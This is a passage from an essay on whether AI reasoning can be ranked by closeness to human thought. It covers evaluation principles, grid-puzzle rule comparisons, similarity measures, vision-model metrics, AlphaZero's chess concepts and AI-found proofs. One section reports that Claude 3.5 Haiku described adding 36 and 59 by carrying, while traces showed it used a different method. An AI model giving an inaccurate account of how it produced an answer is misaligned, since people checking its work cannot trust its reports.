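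Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models' success didn't carry over to a change that hardly affects people's performance, and anyone who wanted to rely on those models needed to know that. But the failure didn't show that the models couldn't work out what the analogy required. If they had worked it out and merely lost count, their mistakes should have clustered around letters near the right one, whereas if they had missed the analogy, they would more often have made the wrong kind of change.

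### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow more of the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. In a keynote lecture at a large AI conference in 2025, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she proposed six principles:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to project human traits onto others.
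2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test other ways of producing the same behaviour.
3. Vary the test to see whether success carries over.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers.
5. Ask whether something unrelated to the ability could be hiding it.
6. Study failures, and publish results that go against your hypothesis.

She illustrates the need for controls with the horse Clever Hans. In 1904, a commission decided that his abilities were genuine. Three years later, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face.

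Her other example concerns human infants. In 2007 researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second team pointed out that the climber bounced at the top after the helper pushed it up. When the team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the other puppet pushed it down, babies reached for that puppet. The original researchers responded with new experiments in 2015, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

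This second case matters for comparisons with AI, because a researcher who tested a machine for "the infant's preference for helpers" in 2010 and found none would have reported a gap between machines and people that may never have existed. Researchers need to doubt claims about human abilities as carefully as claims about artificial ones. Mitchell's first principle addresses the risk of crediting machines with human traits, but not the risk of overestimating people. Her fifth does protect machines from some unfair failures.

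### The same score by different rules

Mitchell's group applied several of these principles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, which compared the rules people and models gave for grid puzzles. Its 480 puzzles, known as ConceptARC, are easier than Chollet's, and each is built around a simple idea such as "inside and outside". Solvers had to complete the final grid and state the rule.

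In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude Sonnet 4 stated it correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. The researchers had chosen these numbers arbitrarily to turn coloured grids into text. Gemini's rule fitted all the examples by accident, but it gave the wrong final grid.

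The table shows how often people and three models from 2025 produced the correct grid, and how often a correct grid came with a wrong or unintended rule. The models received the grids as text and could run programs.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | About 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
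| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |

By score alone, o3 did slightly better than people. The difference between them appeared only when the researchers compared their rules.

The human figure is uncertain because about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing, unclear or otherwise impossible to classify. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since people had the intended rule in about nine out of ten of the cases that the researchers could classify. But the exact difference between the two figures remains unknown.

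People also saw the puzzles as coloured pictures without the code numbers, so they couldn't have sorted the colours by number. Nobody has given people the text version to find out whether they would use the same shortcuts. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that they are challenging the inference, made by others, from high scores on these text puzzles to humanlike abstraction. The rules show that a model can get such scores without it. This is a good answer to that claim, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from the solver and how much from the format.

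Giving the models pictures doesn't make the comparison fair either. With images, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right, or 29.2% if it could run programs, and the other two models stayed below 7%. The models failed partly because they misread the size of the grid. With programs available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but solved only 5.8%. Scores on the text version therefore overestimate what the models understand, and scores on the picture version underestimate it. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the similar example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read.

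The rule a solver states may also differ from the one it used. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the models' grids matched their stated rules. But people in the choice-blindness experiments also gave reasons that fitted the photograph in front of them, and some of those reasons were false. A match is some evidence that the rule produced the answer, but the solver, whether a person or a model, might have found the answer first and then a rule to fit it.

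In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 ideas and examined how models represented them internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, tended to have similar representations, even when their rules and scenes were very different. Puzzles that shared an idea such as "inside and outside" were less likely to be grouped together. So the models had learned some abstractions that apply across many puzzles, but not mainly the ones the puzzles were designed around. Nobody has tested people in the same way, so we don't know whether they would group the puzzles differently.

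The new puzzles also show how much a score depends on the standard for success. The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 63.5% of the grids correctly. Each puzzle had ten grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of this drop comes from requiring ten correct answers, as with the earlier test that required success at five tasks. Someone who got one grid in twenty wrong would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The study reports no human scores on the new puzzles and covers only models with openly available weights, which are less capable than the leading ones.

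### Failures with no human score beside them

The lack of a human comparison was central to a public dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't prevent the collapse.

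Alex Lawsen replied that the researchers had confused reasoning with writing out a very long answer. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three discs and 1,023 for ten. He said that models sometimes stopped because the full list would exceed their output limit, and that they did well when asked for a program to produce the moves. He also pointed out that some larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, yet the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one.

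The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive where it applies. The objection about length explains only some of the failures, since the models began to reason less while they still had space left. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi, which many textbooks include, is a different task from following the method step by step.

The Apple researchers didn't give the puzzles to people. A person who had to write down 1,023 moves with no discs to look at would probably fail too, even if they understood the method perfectly. Someone who got one move in a thousand wrong would finish without an error about 36% of the time. If people failed at similar lengths, the models' collapse would be no reason to think that they reason less well than we do. It would still be a limitation, particularly for anyone who wants a machine to carry out long procedures. If people did much better, the critics would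 have the evidence they lacked. The work on Potemkin understanding also lacks a human comparison, which weakens it.

Even when researchers do test people, they often do it badly. In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, the human scores that researchers compare with an AI's. They concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims about whether AI does better than people.

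The human baseline on ConceptARC depends on whether only first attempts are counted. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gave the human score as 91%, against 52% for the best specialised program and 25% for GPT-4. The 73% in the later paper comes from the same human study, but counts only first attempts. With text and no programs, o3 scored 77.1%, well below 91% but above 73%, so whether people or o3 come out ahead depends on which human score is used. The 73% is the fairer comparison, because o3 also had only one attempt.

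## Whether human-likeness is a single quantity

The grid puzzle results don't show which model is most like a person. On the text version, o3's score was closer to people's than Claude Sonnet 4's was, but Claude was closer in the rules it gave with its correct grids.

Anyone who ranks explanations by their distance from human thought has to resolve such cases, because a ranking puts everything in one order. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who prefer simpler explanations of animal behaviour must first show that the competing explanations can be ordered by complexity.

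### Goodman on similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought similarity was nearly useless as a general notion. In a 1972 essay, later published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), he considers the luggage at an airport check-in desk. An onlooker may notice its shape, size and colour, but the pilot cares about its weight, and the passengers care about its destination and owner. So which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

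Counting shared properties can't show which things are more alike, because Goodman treats a property as a class of things, and every pair of things shares the same number of classes. Suppose the universe contained only a person, a chimpanzee and a chatbot. The person and the chimpanzee would share two classes, the class of those two and the class of all three. The person and the chatbot would also share two. In a universe of *n* things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² classes.

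Goodman agrees that it would be better to count only important properties, which would exclude ones like "being either this person or this chatbot", but says that importance varies with context and interests. He also thinks that once someone has named the property that matters, calling the things "similar" adds nothing. He contrasts this with motion. "It is moving" is incomplete without a frame of reference, but useful once we add one. If we add to "they are similar" that both are red, we could have just said that both are red.

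This argument still allows comparisons with people, as long as whoever makes them says in what respect the two are similar. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept that similarity is useful only if we can specify respects, but argue that comparing two things helps to select them. That may be why "humanlike" seems clear to the person using it. Two researchers may still select different respects and not notice, since they use the same word. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) likewise describes the choice of a numerical measure as a commitment to what we care about in the two systems.

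### Tversky's contrast model

The psychologist Amos Tversky showed how to calculate similarity once someone has chosen the features. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, represents each thing as a set of features and defines the similarity of *a* to *b* as

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

Here A and B are the features of *a* and *b*, A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only *a* has, and B − A those that only *b* has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that can't be negative. The formula gives a family of scales rather than a single one. If α and β are zero, only shared features count, and if θ is zero, only differences do.

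Tversky thought that people who judge how similar *a* is to *b* concentrate on *a*, which makes α larger than β. The formula then predicts that a less prominent thing will seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Of the 69 students he asked in Israel, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Other students rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, and on average gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

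Suppose a chatbot and a person share features worth 6, while the chatbot's other features are worth 2 and the person's are worth 5. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the chatbot to the person is 6 − 1.6 − 1 = 3.4, and the similarity of the person to the chatbot is 6 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.6. Someone can therefore think that chatbots are quite like people but that people are not much like chatbots. Similarity differs in this way from distance, which is the same in both directions.

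Distances also have to obey the triangle inequality, which means that two places close to a third can't be very far from each other. Tversky casts doubt on whether similarity does, with an example based on William James. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Similarly, a model might make the same mistakes as a young child, and the child might learn the way an adult does, without the model and the adult having much in common.

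Tversky was describing how people judge similarity, so the asymmetry may come from the people judging rather than from the things they compare. He also accepted that similarity is symmetric in many contexts. But researchers who call one explanation more humanlike than another without measuring anything are making the kind of similarity judgement he described.

The model also needs a list of features, and *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity. If someone lists "keeps track of where Maxi thinks the chocolate is" as a feature that a child and a language model share, they have already decided that what happens in the two is similar enough to go under one description, which is what the comparison was supposed to test.

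### Answers, mistakes, steps and representations

A system can resemble people in the answers it gives, the mistakes it makes, the steps it takes or the way it represents information internally. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses two methods of sorting a list to illustrate how different steps can produce the same answers. Quicksort picks one item and separates the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, then does the same with each group. Mergesort sorts the two halves of the list and merges them. Both always return the same sorted list, so nobody could tell them apart by their output.

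Internal representations can also differ in more than one way. A common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether the same pairs of images produce similar activity in both systems. If a handwritten 1 and 7 produce similar activity in one system but not in the other, the similarity score falls. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and used an extra training signal to change how their units were organised. The scores from this method and two related ones stayed the same, although the networks now differed in which parts of an image they relied on and how well they handled unfamiliar images. Bertram and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with two measurements, one of what a system does and one of how it is organised to do it.

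Combining such measurements into one score requires weights. Suppose researchers rate two systems from 0 to 1 on how closely they match people in three respects.

| System | Answers | Mistakes | Steps | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

B is more humanlike if answers, mistakes and steps count equally, but A is more humanlike if answers count for 60%. When mistakes and steps split the remaining weight equally, A is more humanlike whenever answers count for more than half. The two researchers already agree on every rating but prefer different weights, so more precise ratings would not resolve their disagreement.

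### Error consistency

Mistakes are often more revealing than correct answers, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Geirhos and his colleagues adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure whether two systems make errors on the same items. They call the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. If each system is 90% accurate, both would be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 85% of items, then κ = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

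On a test of 200 images, each of these systems would get 20 wrong. They would have five errors in common, compared with the two expected by chance. Their agreement of 85% is high mostly because the test was easy.

Geirhos and colleagues used this measure to compare people with 16 image-recognition networks. People agreed with one another well beyond chance about which images were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But on line drawings, and on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, agreement between people and networks was close to chance. The team concluded that people and these networks probably used very different strategies. In the team's view, shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two systems may find the same blurred photograph difficult for different reasons.

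Error consistency also depends on accuracy, although the formula corrects for chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that κ can reach 1 only if both systems are equally accurate. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and a model 95%. Even if the person also made all the model's mistakes, they would agree on only 80% of items. They would be expected to agree on 72.5% by chance, so κ could not exceed about 0.27. A model with no errors at all would always score 0. A very accurate model may therefore look unlike people just because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues suggest avoiding this by choosing items that people get right half the time.

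### Whether the measures agree

If human-likeness were a single quantity, different ways of measuring it should put models in roughly the same order. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, mainly with data from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks vision models by how well they match the brains and behaviour of primates, including people. For the 80 models with results on all 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.198, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Some brain measures correlated negatively with behavioural measures.

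Similar measures agreed with one another, with some exceptions. One behavioural test checks whether a model picks the same odd one out of three pictures as people do. Its results correlated better with measures of an early visual area of the brain than with other behavioural tests. Another measure compares the parts of an image that a model relies on with the parts that people attend to, and it did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

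Brain-Score ranked models by averaging each one's brain score and behaviour score. Behaviour scores varied more, so they had more influence on the ranking. The top two models ranked 71st and 75th on the brain measures. When Ahlert and colleagues used the same measurements but averaged the models' ranks on each measure instead of their scores, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.47 with the old one.

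Low correlations don't prove that human-likeness has many dimensions, because noisy or badly designed measures would also disagree. Ahlert and colleagues say that their conclusion assumes the measures are sound. Klein and colleagues later found that the error-consistency scores on Brain-Score were so uncertain that any of the models ranked second to tenth could have been second. When they reanalysed an influential comparison of 52 models with people, the general gap between people and models held up, but many differences between individual models did not. Still, noise doesn't easily explain why measures of similar things agree better than measures of different things.

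In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They gave 45 models four visual tasks, including picking the odd colour out of three and recognising objects from their silhouettes. Correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the networks that only analyse images, the one that judged colours most like people was in the middle of the group at judging objects.

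On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of these were as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another's. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model was less consistent with people's errors. Athreya and Malladi say that this gap between accuracy and error consistency is not a product of the measure. The limit that Klein and colleagues describe must explain some of the gap, because most of the models were more accurate than people, but it can't explain all of it, because the four models that were as consistent as people were also more accurate. The silhouette task had only 80 images, and Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

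Measures of similarity between models and brains give conflicting results, so some researchers have looked for the correct measure. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) says that there is little consensus on which one is correct. There may be no single correct measure, because some of them assess different properties. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of everything a system represents, from local ones, which check whether each item has the same neighbours. Two systems can match on a local measure and differ on a global one, just as two maps can show the same towns next to each other but different distances between the north and south coasts.

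However, several measures may address the same question. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, many popular measures are closely related, and two that researchers treat as separate become mathematically equivalent after one small adjustment. The article also warns against confusing similarity with prediction, because a network's activity may predict a brain's activity very well even when the brain's activity predicts the network's badly. This asymmetry is in the data, unlike Tversky's, which might have been a quirk of human judgement.

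### Which human is the reference

Measuring human-likeness also requires choosing which humans to compare with. A model that says Maxi will look in the green cupboard matches the youngest children in Wimmer and Perner's study, but not most of the older ones. Specifying an age isn't enough either, because the age at which children pass the test varies with culture. Buckner's rule that children should be able to meet the standard for a capacity doesn't settle which human a machine should resemble, because many different people can meet the same standard.

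Human-likeness also depends on the expertise of the people used for comparison. The algebra students who replaced an unfamiliar definition with something from school were reasoning in a recognisably human way, and so is a mathematician who applies the definition correctly. A model that made the students' mistakes would be more like them and less like the mathematician. Calling it more or less humanlike than a model that applied the definition correctly would just express a preference for the students or the mathematician as the standard.

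Researchers often use the average person instead, but the average may not resemble anyone. Suppose three people answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong. The majority answer is then right every time. A machine that makes no mistakes agrees with the majority on all three questions, but each person agrees with the majority on only two, so the machine scores as more human-like than any of the people. Athreya and Malladi measure agreement on silhouettes by comparing models with the most common answer among ten observers, though their error-consistency score avoids the problem by accounting for how many observers got each image right.

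A better approach is to ask whether a machine differs from people more than people differ from one another. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) warns that variation in brain-similarity measures can be smaller than the variation between individual subjects, which makes it hard to draw clear conclusions. The 2025 work on inter-animal transforms uses comparisons between animals to decide how strict a measure should be, since a measure is too strict if one healthy brain fails to match another on it. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compares the pattern of a model's match across several brain regions, rather than a single score, with the pattern found between brains.

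Comparing a machine with the range of human variation makes it clear what it means to call the machine humanlike in some respect. But the range differs from one respect to another. Nearly all people may give the same answer to a sum but reach it in very different ways, so a machine could be well within the human range for methods and outside it for answers. Someone who wanted a single score would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

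### Another species as the reference

In *Zoomorphism*, the philosopher Bence Nanay proposes reversing anthropomorphism by explaining people, as far as possible, with mental states that we know from other animals. He thinks researchers should add a new kind of mental state only when the animal ones can't explain what people do.

Nanay argues that scientists already work this way. Edward Tolman concluded from rats' behaviour that they had mental maps, then suggested that people had them too. Nanay thinks philosophers should do the same instead of relying on introspection, which he considers unreliable for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave. He also points out that scientists can perform experiments on animals that would be unethical on people, and so have more evidence for choosing between explanations.

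If the rat were the standard, navigating by a mental map would be the ordinary case. Explaining navigation by verbal reasoning would need extra support, even when the navigator was a person, because working out a route in words would depart from the standard. The processes would be the same as before, and only their distance from the standard would have changed.

Nanay doesn't use animals to rank minds, though, and he expects them to explain only part of human thought. He also has to choose which animal to use, much as others have to choose which human, because animal minds vary enormously between the jellyfish and the bonobo. A bonobo is more likely to behave as we do, but scientists can do more invasive experiments on species less closely related to us. He says the choice depends on the case. The scope for invasive experiments would favour neural networks over any animal, since researchers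 can inspect and alter every part of them, but he gives no reason to think that networks share our mental states.

Which abilities go together also varies between species. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, describes a review by a team led by Juliane Bräuer and Natalie Uomini of 40 years of research. They argue that psychologists have wrongly expected the same cognitive skills to occur together in other animals as in people. Chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly sophisticated in one area but do poorly in others that researchers had thought were linked to it. Some species also do better than people at certain tasks, including navigation and waiting for a larger reward.

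This helps to explain why a single scale can seem natural. If people who do well at one thing tend to do well at the others, most ways of weighting their scores will put them in much the same order. The weights matter a great deal for systems like A and B, which are ahead in different respects. A scale that summarises differences among people fairly well may therefore be arbitrary when applied to crows or language models, even if every score in it is accurate.

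### Partial orders and purposes

A defender of the ranking can reply that it doesn't have to cover every case. Suppose a system C scores 0.5 for answers, 0.3 for mistakes and 0.1 for steps. A and B both score higher than C on all three, so C is less humanlike than either of them whatever the weights. This ranking is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs and leaves others, such as A and B, unranked. Tversky's theory also contains a partial order. In it, *b* is more similar to *a* than *c* is if *b* shares with *a* every feature that *c* does, plus others, and every difference between *a* and *b* is also a difference between *a* and *c*. In block capitals, for instance, E is more similar to F than to I.

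This is a good reply, and it preserves some ordinary claims, such as that a chimpanzee's mind is more like ours than a jellyfish's. But a partial order ranks fewer pairs as the number of respects grows. If two systems were equally likely to be ahead in each respect, and the respects were independent, one system would lead in all three respects a quarter of the time. With ten respects, one would lead in all of them about once in 500 comparisons. Real measures are somewhat positively correlated, so one system leads in every respect more often than this, but the correlations that Ahlert and colleagues found are mostly too low to make that the usual result.

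The defender can also let the purpose of a comparison decide the weights. Statisticians combine the prices of things as different as bread, rent and petrol into one index, weighting each by how much households spend on it. Some uses of AI also give a reason for choosing particular weights. A designer who wants a model to predict whether readers will confuse two colours on a chart needs it to group colours as people do, whatever steps it takes. A teacher who wants to know which exam questions students will find hard needs a model that makes the mistakes students make, and a more accurate model could be worse for this. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) similarly advises choosing a measure for comparing internal representations by what it needs to tell apart rather than by its popularity.

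Researchers would have to state the purpose before they saw the scores. Otherwise, they could pick the weights that favoured their preferred system. The result would hold only for that purpose. The designer's best model might be useless to the teacher, and neither would have learned which model thinks more like a person in general.

Someone who ranks explanations of the answer about Maxi usually wants to know which is more human-like overall. A partial order may not settle that, because an explanation that credits the model with a rule about where people look could match some people's steps better than one that credits it with reasoning about beliefs, but match their mistakes worse. To predict how the model will answer the next story, one can compare the two explanations' predictions, and it makes no difference which explanation is closer to human thought.

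## Whether less humanlike means lower

Even if researchers agreed on how to measure distance from human thought, they would still have to show that more distant processes are worse. "Lower" could mean that a process works in few cases, that small changes make it fail, or that a system can't put it to new uses. A table of memorised sums is lower than a method of addition in the first sense, because it gives only the sums it contains.

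If processes less like human thought tended to have these faults, most humanlike processes would be general and most others would be narrow or fragile. The table gives an example of each combination. Following Millière and Rathkopf, "general" means general at a particular task rather than good at everything.

| | General at its task | Narrow or fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Adding in columns and carrying | Reciting the times tables |
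| Not humanlike | AlphaZero's plans in chess | Recognising an object by a watermark on the photograph |

Human processes can be narrow too. Someone who has memorised the times tables, for example, can recall 7 × 8 but not 17 × 18. Ranking processes by human-likeness could still be reasonable despite a few exceptions if unhumanlike processes were usually narrow. Whether the ranking is justified therefore depends on how good the examples of unhumanlike but general processes are, and on whether human-likeness predicts generality across many systems.

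### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately.

One path estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

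The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from 95, because the neighbouring numbers that end in 5 are 85 and 105. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is 10 too low. A person who adds in columns and forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their trace showed no such steps. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. This is a reason to distrust the model's account of its method, as with the false reasons people gave in the choice-blindness experiments, but not a reason to rate the method lower.

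Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that the trace follows the steps of a "replacement model", a more readable approximation of part of the original network, so it may miss some of what the original does. The researchers therefore also intervened in the original model while it completed a citation, a task that didn't look like addition. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 59 to get the year, 1995. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998.

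The same component was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. The model can therefore put this part of its method to new uses, an ability that "lower" processes are supposed to lack.

A rough size and a last digit aren't enough to add long numbers. An estimate can be wrong by about 5% and still be within 5 of 95, but it has to be accurate to about 0.0005% to be within 5 of 950,000. For long numbers, the model would need some further way to find the digits in between. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so the model's method is less general than carrying, though more general than a list of memorised sums. This ranking follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on how people add.

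It is also unclear how unhumanlike the method is. To work out 36 + 59, many people would add 60 to 36 and take away 1, and some check a written sum by its rough size or its last digit. The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children solve simple sums in several ways, such as counting up from the larger number or recalling the answer, and that the same child may solve the same sum differently on different days. Like most adults, the model has memorised single-digit sums. The strangest part of its method is that it combines a rough answer with an exact last digit and never carries.

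Other language models seem to do arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several models relied on many simple rules, each responding to a pattern such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. Together, such narrow rules can cover a wide range of sums, though the researchers' name for them, a "bag of heuristics", makes the method sound inferior. A better objection is that the parts may conflict, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference. But such interference causes wrong answers, so researchers can measure it by testing the network.

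### Chess plans that surprised grandmasters

AlphaZero is a better example of a general process that people don't share. It learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet it plays better than any person. But *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of its internal representations correspond closely to human chess concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The team thinks the deeper layers drive the network's superior play, although these layers may just drop descriptions of the board that are no longer needed for choosing a move.

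In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers searched its internal state for patterns that distinguished the continuations it preferred from ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

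They then tested whether examples of each candidate could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because these did not fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than grandmasters' games.

Finally, they tried to teach some of the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

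| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked its opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the enemy king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called a similar idea in another puzzle "not natural".

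The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. Four people are too few to show how well such concepts can be taught, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though players this strong routinely do that anyway.

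These doubts are about whether the grandmasters learned the concepts, not whether AlphaZero's plans work. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, the ranking has a further problem. A plan that only AlphaZero had used would become a human one, and AlphaZero's process would rise in the ranking even though AlphaZero had not changed.

### Proofs and understanding

AI has also gone beyond what people had achieved in mathematics. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic posted a five-page proof on 2 December 2026, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. The problem asks, roughly, whether every well-behaved transformation of an infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. The proof constructs a transformation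 that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The process that found this proof achieved at least as much as people had, so in that sense it was not lower. But AlphaZero's plans are stronger evidence that an unhumanlike process can be general, because mathematicians can follow this proof step by step, and the proof alone doesn't show whether the model searched for it as a mathematician would.

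In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

If the goal is for people to understand mathematics, a proof's value depends on how much they learn from it. Someone who ranks processes by human-likeness might still value a machine's proof less because the machine doesn't understand it, but a human proof can be obscure too. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, in October 2026, and how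 researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People can evidently build on an AI's proof, however the AI found it.

The medallists' point does apply to tests of AI. As with chess and professional exams, a success that shows wider ability in a person may not show it in a model. Researchers can check by asking the model to adapt its proof to related problems. If it can't, its ability is narrower than the proof suggests. That failure would be a good reason to call the ability lower, however close or far the model's reasoning is from human thought.

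### Vision networks and primate brains

Individual cases can't show how often unhumanlike processes are general. Vision research is more useful, because scientists have compared hundreds of image-recognition networks with primate brains. For years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to better predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area that responds to objects.

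Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend has reversed. The best networks' predictions of the neurons' responses improved until accuracy on ImageNet reached about 70%. At that point, the predictions accounted for roughly half the variation in the responses. Beyond it, more accurate networks made worse predictions. On a version of ImageNet that researchers had also given to people, 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of these four, released in 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than a network from 2019.

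The more accurate networks also relied on different parts of the image than people did. Linsley and colleagues had people mark the regions that helped them recognise each object. In the network that agreed best with people, the important regions explained about half the variation in the regions people marked. More accurate networks agreed much less with people and often used backgrounds or watermarks.

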